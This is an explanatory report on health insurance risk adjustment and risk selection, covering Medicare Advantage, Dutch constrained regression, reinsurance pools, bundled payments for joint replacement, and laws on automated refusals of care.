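Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, describe the risk adjustment formula that Medicare introduced in 2004 to pay its private plans more for sicker members. It works in three steps:

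1. Medicare takes the records of people in the traditional program and runs a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic adds to a person's spending. The characteristics include age, sex and about 70 categories of disease diagnosed in the previous year.
2. It adds up the estimates for each member of a private plan and scales the result so that an average person scores 1.
3. It multiplies the score by a benchmark amount for the member's county.

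Suppose the benchmark is $10,000 and a woman scores 0.45 for her age and sex, 0.30 for diabetes and 0.35 for heart failure. Her total is 1.10, so her plan receives $11,000 for the year.

The previous formula, which relied mainly on demographics, explained about 1 percent of the variation in people's spending, while the new one explained 11 percent. Most of the rest is unpredictable, but earlier research suggested that insurers could predict at least 20 to 25 percent of the total variation.

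An ordinary regression predicts average spending correctly for every group that has its own variable, at least in the data used to fit it, but not necessarily for other groups. Suppose that of 100 people with no recorded disease, 90 are healthy and cost $1,000 each, and ten have illnesses that the formula misses and cost $5,000 each. The formula predicts $1,400 for everyone, so an insurer paid that amount gains $400 on each healthy person and loses $3,600 on each sick one.

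Adding another variable is not always a good solution. Van Kleef, van Vliet and Oskam (2023), in *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets*, point out that health surveys can identify profitable members, but the surveys don't cover the whole population. Several years of hospital spending below about €600 is also a good sign of health, but if insurers received more for members who spent above that amount, they would have a reason to push people past it.

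### Underpaid groups in the Netherlands

The Netherlands has one of the world's most elaborate formulas. Everyone there must buy basic insurance. Insurers must accept all applicants and charge everyone on the same plan the same premium, so they depend on the formula to make up for differences in their customers' health.

Under the 2014 version, insurers lost an average of €331 per person per year on people with at least one chronic condition and gained €152 on everyone else (van de Ven, van Vliet and van Kleef, 2016, *How can the regulator show evidence of (no) risk selection*). They lost €670 on the 20% of people in the worst physical health. Without any risk adjustment, the losses on these two groups would have been four to five times as large.

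Later versions of the formula were better but still left a gap. Using doctors' records, van Kleef, van Vliet and Oskam found that under the 2021 version, an insurer was €165 a year better off with a member who had no chronic disease than with a member who had one. The difference was €556 between people who called their health good or very good and those who did not.

### Forcing the regression to pay a group correctly

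Constrained regression can correct the payment for a group without adding a variable for that group. Ordinary regression finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors, Σ(Yₖ − Ŷₖ)², where Yₖ is what person k spent and Ŷₖ is the prediction. Constrained regression minimizes the same sum, but only over coefficients that make the group's average prediction equal its average spending.

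Zink and Rose tested this on people with mental health or substance use disorders in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (2019). They used insurance records for 100,000 Americans aged 21 to 63 to predict 2016 spending from age, sex and 62 disease categories recorded in 2015.

| | Ordinary regression | Constrained regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for people with these disorders | −$1,872 | −$46 |
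| Average error for everyone else | +$293 | +$4 |
| Share of variation explained | 12.9% | 12.4% |

The constraint removed 98 percent of the underpayment for the group and made the overall fit about 4 percent worse. A small error remains because Zink and Rose tested each formula on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

Payments can be correct on average for a group and still be far off for many people in it. Doctors had recorded one of these disorders for 13.8 percent of the sample, but the formula's disease categories would have identified only 2.6 percent. If the whole correction were made through those categories, the payment for each person identified would have to rise by about $9,700, and insurers would receive nothing extra for the other four fifths of the group. The actual correction also changed other coefficients, but the largest relative increase, 180 percent, was for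 schizophrenia. An insurer might therefore welcome people with schizophrenia and still lose money on people with milder disorders.

Zink and Rose also tried adding a penalty for underpayment to the objective. In theory, the right penalty gives the same result as a limit on underpayment. But their penalty became a reward once the group was overpaid. When they set it too high, the formula greatly overpaid the group and explained only 9 percent of the variation.

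Constraints can make predictions less accurate when the regression has the wrong form. In one simulation of this problem, adding the constraint reduced the share of variation explained from 56 percent to below zero, so predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate.

The study examined payments and did not test whether anyone received better care. A correct payment gives an insurer less reason to discourage people with mental disorders from enrolling, but refusing to cover their therapy would still save it money that year.

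### The Dutch constraint in use

In 2024, the Dutch government added a constraint to its formula requiring payments to match average spending both for people with several years of high drug costs and for people without. *Evaluatie risicoverevening 2024 & 2025* (van Kleef and van Vliet, 2025) found that this almost eliminated the average gain on people without a chronic disease and the average loss on people with one. But people at high risk of anxiety or depression still cost insurers about €700 a year more than they brought in.

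The table gives results from van Kleef, van Vliet and Vanhommerig's *WPR-analyse risicoverevening 2026* (2026). They applied the 2026 formula to 2023 spending and grouped people by the diagnoses in their family doctors' 2022 records.

| Diagnosis | Average cost | Insurer's result without the constraint | Insurer's result with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | €7,587 | +€956 | +€1,169 |
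| Diabetes | €8,299 | −€73 | +€150 |
| Chronic lung disease (COPD) | €9,667 | −€445 | −€214 |
| Heart failure | €14,470 | −€950 | −€684 |
| Depression | €6,610 | −€473 | −€360 |
| Chronic alcohol misuse | €9,974 | −€1,507 | −€1,396 |
| Suicide attempt | €17,416 | −€3,803 | −€3,694 |

The constraint more than halved the loss on people with COPD and turned a small loss on people with diabetes into a gain. It made little difference for people who had attempted suicide, presumably because fewer of them had taken expensive drugs for years. About a fifth of the population had a psychological complaint or disorder on record, and insurers lost an average of €213 a year on each of them.

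Better payments also weaken the incentive to save. The Dutch formula is based partly on the care people used in earlier years, so an insurer that reduces its members' use of care later receives less for them. The 2026 evaluation estimates that an insurer keeps 71 percent of a lasting saving from lower prices for physical health care, but only 27 percent of one from lower use. Keeping so little of the saving from lower use gives insurers less reason to refuse care, but also less reason to prevent illness or cut waste. For medical equipment, a new variable based on past costs reduces later payments so much that an insurer that saves money may end up worse off.

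### How Medicare plans responded

Before 2004, a private Medicare plan received roughly the same amount for a healthy 70-year-old as for a sick one, so it gained by enrolling healthy people. Brown and colleagues use a simple example to show how risk adjustment changed this. A third of people are healthy and cost $5,000, a third have cancer in remission and cost $6,000, and a third are having chemotherapy and cost $13,000. (The dollar amounts are illustrative.)

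| | Cost | Payment before | Payment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $5,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Cancer in remission | $6,000 | $8,000 | $9,500 |
| Chemotherapy | $13,000 | $8,000 | $9,500 |

Before risk adjustment, the plan gains $3,000 on a healthy member. Afterwards it gains nothing on a healthy member but $3,500 on someone in remission, so its best strategy is to look for cancer patients who are doing well. It still loses money on people having chemotherapy. Thomas Scully, who ran Medicare from 2001 to 2003, later said of the old system that "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000."

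To test whether plans behaved this way, Brown and colleagues used a survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to their medical claims. They compared people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan with people who stayed. Before 2004, those who moved had risk scores 0.305 lower on average. Risk adjustment closed about a third of that gap, so the plans enrolled more people with serious diagnoses. But after 2004, the people who moved had cost over $1,200 a year less than their scores predicted, relative to those who stayed and to the earlier period.

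The researchers estimate that this selection raised overpayments by $317 per member per year. Medicare also raised its payment rates at the time, partly to help plans adjust, and with those increases the rise was between $736 and $988. The estimates are uncertain because private plans did not report their costs, so the researchers had to use death rates instead. In the published paper, they conclude only that they found no evidence of a net fall in overpayments. In an earlier version, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2011) stated more definitely that overpayments had risen, and put them at $30 billion in 2006. MedPAC later found almost the same degree of selection in 2007 and 2008, but another study found that it had weakened.

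The study does not explain how plans attracted these members. They may have advertised to groups who cost less than the new formula paid for their diagnosis. For Hispanic people with heart failure, for example, the difference was $3,500 a year. The formula also put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in one category, although breast cancer costs less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in that category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not.

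The most expensive people were still unattractive to insure, because those with the highest 1 percent of risk scores cost nearly $6,000 a year more than the new formula paid for them.

### Drug lists and Spanish cancer patients

An insurer can use its list of covered drugs to discourage unprofitable people from enrolling. *Screening in Contract Design* (Michael Geruso, Timothy Layton and Daniel Prinz, 2019) found that in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces for individual insurance, risk adjustment and reinsurance had removed the incentive to avoid most kinds of members. But people who used certain classes of drugs were still predictably unprofitable, and marketplace plans restricted those classes more heavily than employers' plans, which have much less reason to use a drug list to keep sick people away.

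Government employees in Spain can choose each year between the public health service and a private insurer, which receives a fixed payment adjusted only for age. *Unravelling risk selection in Spanish general government employee mutual funds* (Pinilla, López-Valcárcel and Bernal-Delgado, 2024) reports that the largest of the three funds covering these employees paid insurers about €111 a month for people aged 75 and over, while the public service spent an average of €351 on people of that age. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, because the payment excludes drugs and some expensive services.

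If private insurers were driving cancer patients away, more of those patients should turn up in public hospitals. The researchers examined about three million admissions to public hospitals in the Valencia region from 2010 to 2015, including 18,678 admissions of government employees and their family members who had chosen public care. They matched these with admissions of other people of the same age and sex from the same municipality in the same year. Cancer accounted for about 13.1 percent of the government employees' and family members' admissions and 10.3 percent of the matched admissions. Lymphoma accounted for about 1.9 and 0.7 percent. In a national survey, government employees were no more likely than other people to have cancer.

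This evidence is indirect, because cancer patients may have chosen the public service without any pressure from an insurer, simply because they thought its hospitals were better. But Spain's ombudsman had reported that private insurers were ceasing to treat some members, mainly in cancer care and psychiatry, which makes it more plausible that insurers were deliberately avoiding these patients.

### Surgeons and bundled payments

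Similar problems can arise when the payer shifts costs to hospitals and doctors. In 2016 Medicare began a program for hip and knee replacements that makes hospitals in selected areas responsible for the cost of the operation and the following 90 days of care. As *Association of the Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model With Disparities* explains, a hospital can earn a bonus for spending less than a target price and pays a penalty for spending more. The target price depends on the type of case and whether the patient has a fracture, but not on the patient's income.

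*A Framework for the Design of Risk-Adjustment Models* (Panturu, van Kleef and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found surgeons in this program excluding high-risk patients, such as people who were very overweight or had poorly controlled diabetes. The surgeons expected the payment for those patients to be too low.

Other studies found little or no change in who had surgery. According to *Association of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement*, earlier evaluations found that spending on follow-up care fell without any change in the share of operations on high-risk patients. *Association of Medicare Mandatory Bundled Payment Reform With Joint Replacement Surgery Use* found that the program had not widened the gap in surgery use between people with and without dementia, except that people diagnosed with dementia in the past year fell slightly further behind in knee replacements.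 Even where the overall share of high-risk patients stayed the same, some surgeons may have turned these patients away, leaving them to find another surgeon.

The program did put hospitals with poorer patients at a disadvantage. *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes* (Kim, Meath and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,165 hospitals and found that those with many low-income patients had to make larger cuts to earn a bonus, and earned one less often.

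### Reinsurance and high-cost pools

Risk adjustment pays for costs that a formula predicts. Reinsurance pays part of a member's actual bills once they pass a threshold, so it protects the insurer even when the formula didn't predict the costs.

Since 2018, all insurers in the American marketplaces have paid into a shared pool that covers 60 percent of a member's costs above $1 million. If a member's care costs $1.5 million, the pool pays $300,000 and the insurer pays $1.2 million. A further $100,000 treatment would cost the insurer only $40,000, so the pool greatly reduces what the insurer would save by refusing it. But the pool does not protect a member with bills of $150,000, who is also far into the expensive tail.

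The Dutch scheme has a lower threshold and pays more. At 2023 prices, it covers 75 percent of an insured person's physical health costs between €400,000 and €1.25 million, and 90 percent of costs above that. For a patient whose care costs €1.5 million, it pays €862,500 and the insurer pays the remaining €637,500. But so few people reach the threshold that only 0.53 percent of all spending passes through the scheme. It reduces the insurer's average loss on people who have attempted suicide from €3,694 to €3,577 and barely changes the loss on people with depression.

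A pool could reach more people if insurers chose its members in advance. *High-risk pooling for mitigating risk selection incentives in health insurance markets* (Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar, 2024) simulates this with Dutch survey data. Each insurer predicts how far each member's costs will exceed what the formula pays, and puts the 1 to 5 percent with the largest predicted losses in a pool. All insurers then share the part of those members' losses above a threshold.

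| Share of members in the pool | Reduction in the incentive to select members | Reduction in the incentive to control costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 5% | 43% | 4.4 percentage points |

The first column measures the average gains and losses on five groups, four with serious diseases and one with no chronic condition. The second measures how much of a 10 percent rise in spending the insurer would get back from the pool.

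Even the smaller pool almost halved insurers' losses on people who had had cancer or a heart attack. It did hardly anything for people with migraine, because insurers would rarely put them in the pool.

An insurer can lose all incentive to control some patients' costs even when the average loss of cost control is modest. With the smaller pool, the insurer stops paying once a member's costs exceed the formula's prediction by €12,961. After that, it has no financial reason to question another scan or an extra week in hospital, even if the patient gains nothing from it. The evidence on long-term care hospitals suggests that some very expensive care does little good, and a pool would protect spending on that care as well as on useful care.

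The Dutch study simulated payments and did not observe what insurers do. There is little direct evidence on whether reinsurance leads insurers to approve more care for their most expensive members.

### Coverage rules for Medicare Advantage

Regulators can also restrict refusals directly. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. They can write their own only where Medicare's are incomplete, and they must publish those criteria with the supporting evidence. If a doctor orders care in a rehabilitation hospital and the patient meets Medicare's criteria for it, the plan cannot insist on a cheaper nursing facility.

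The rule did not clearly reduce refusals. Between 2022 and June 2024, the share of inpatient rehabilitation requests refused fell by about five percentage points at UnitedHealthcare but rose by about three at both Humana and CVS. Comparing a full year with a single month is a crude test, and refusals might have been higher without the rule. Still, the three largest insurers were refusing at least half of these requests five months after it took effect.

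The rule is weaker for long-term care hospitals, for which Medicare has no detailed admission criteria. Between 2022 and June 2024, refusals for these hospitals also fell at UnitedHealthcare and rose at the other two insurers.

### Laws on automated refusals and rights of appeal

Several states have passed laws about software that reviews requests for care. A 2024 California law lets only licensed clinicians refuse care as medically unnecessary, and it requires insurers' software to consider the patient's own circumstances instead of relying only on group data. In 2025, Arizona required a medical director to review such refusals individually, and Texas barred reviewers from using automated systems to make them. These laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because federal law governs both.

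No published evaluation seems to have measured how these laws affect patients, but the refusal rule from earlier in this report suggests what to expect. Suppose one refusal in ten is reversed on appeal and the expected penalty is $30. If a doctor spends 1.2 seconds on each claim, as Cigna's reportedly did, the insurer gains by refusing any bill above about $33. If the law requires the doctor to spend ten minutes, at a cost of $25, the threshold rises to about $61. That protects someone with a $50 blood test, but refusing a $10,000 hospital stay would still save the insurer about $8,900. Raising the cost of review would not help the second patient, though human review could if the doctor made better decisions than the software.

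Appeal rights have a similar weakness. Suppose every refusal automatically went to an independent reviewer, who reversed half of them. With a review cost of $150 and the same $30 penalty, the insurer would still gain an average of $4,820 by refusing a $10,000 stay. To remove that gain, the law could make an insurer that lost an appeal pay a penalty equal to the bill, on top of paying for the care. If only one refusal in ten were reversed, because few patients appealed, the penalty would have to be about nine times the bill. An insurer facing penalties that large might also approve expensive treatment that did no good.

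### Groups and actions that the rules leave out

Each of these protections depends on someone naming the right group or action. Zink and Rose warn that the choice of groups may favor large ones with well-funded advocates, and that insurers may be underpaid for many lesser-known groups without anyone noticing. A regulator can correct payments only for people it can identify in its data, and American risk adjustment has no individual data on poverty or housing.

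Helping one group does not necessarily hurt the others. In simulations by Zink and Rose, correcting payments for one group generally had little effect on a second. The Dutch constraint slightly reduced the average error across 41 groups with psychological complaints and disorders, although it did not include those groups. Insurers still have an incentive to avoid the people for whom they remain underpaid, and many lawful ways to do so.

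Dutch insurers cannot turn down an applicant, but van de Ven and colleagues list other methods of risk selection, such as selective advertising, group contracts, supplementary insurance and instructions to sales agents. Using records of more than 16 million people, they found significant risk selection at most insurers among people who switched companies. Their definition of selection includes the effects of people's own choices, so the result does not prove that the insurers intended it.

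Some of these methods are hard to forbid because they have legitimate uses. An insurer may contract with only a few hospitals to get lower prices, to keep away patients who need the other hospitals, or both. Care that an insurer never offers is even harder to regulate. If an insurer opened an excellent clinic for patients it loses money on, more of them would join, and it would have to raise everyone's premium. A law can stop the insurer from turning those patients away, but a law requiring it to open the clinic would be much harder to write.
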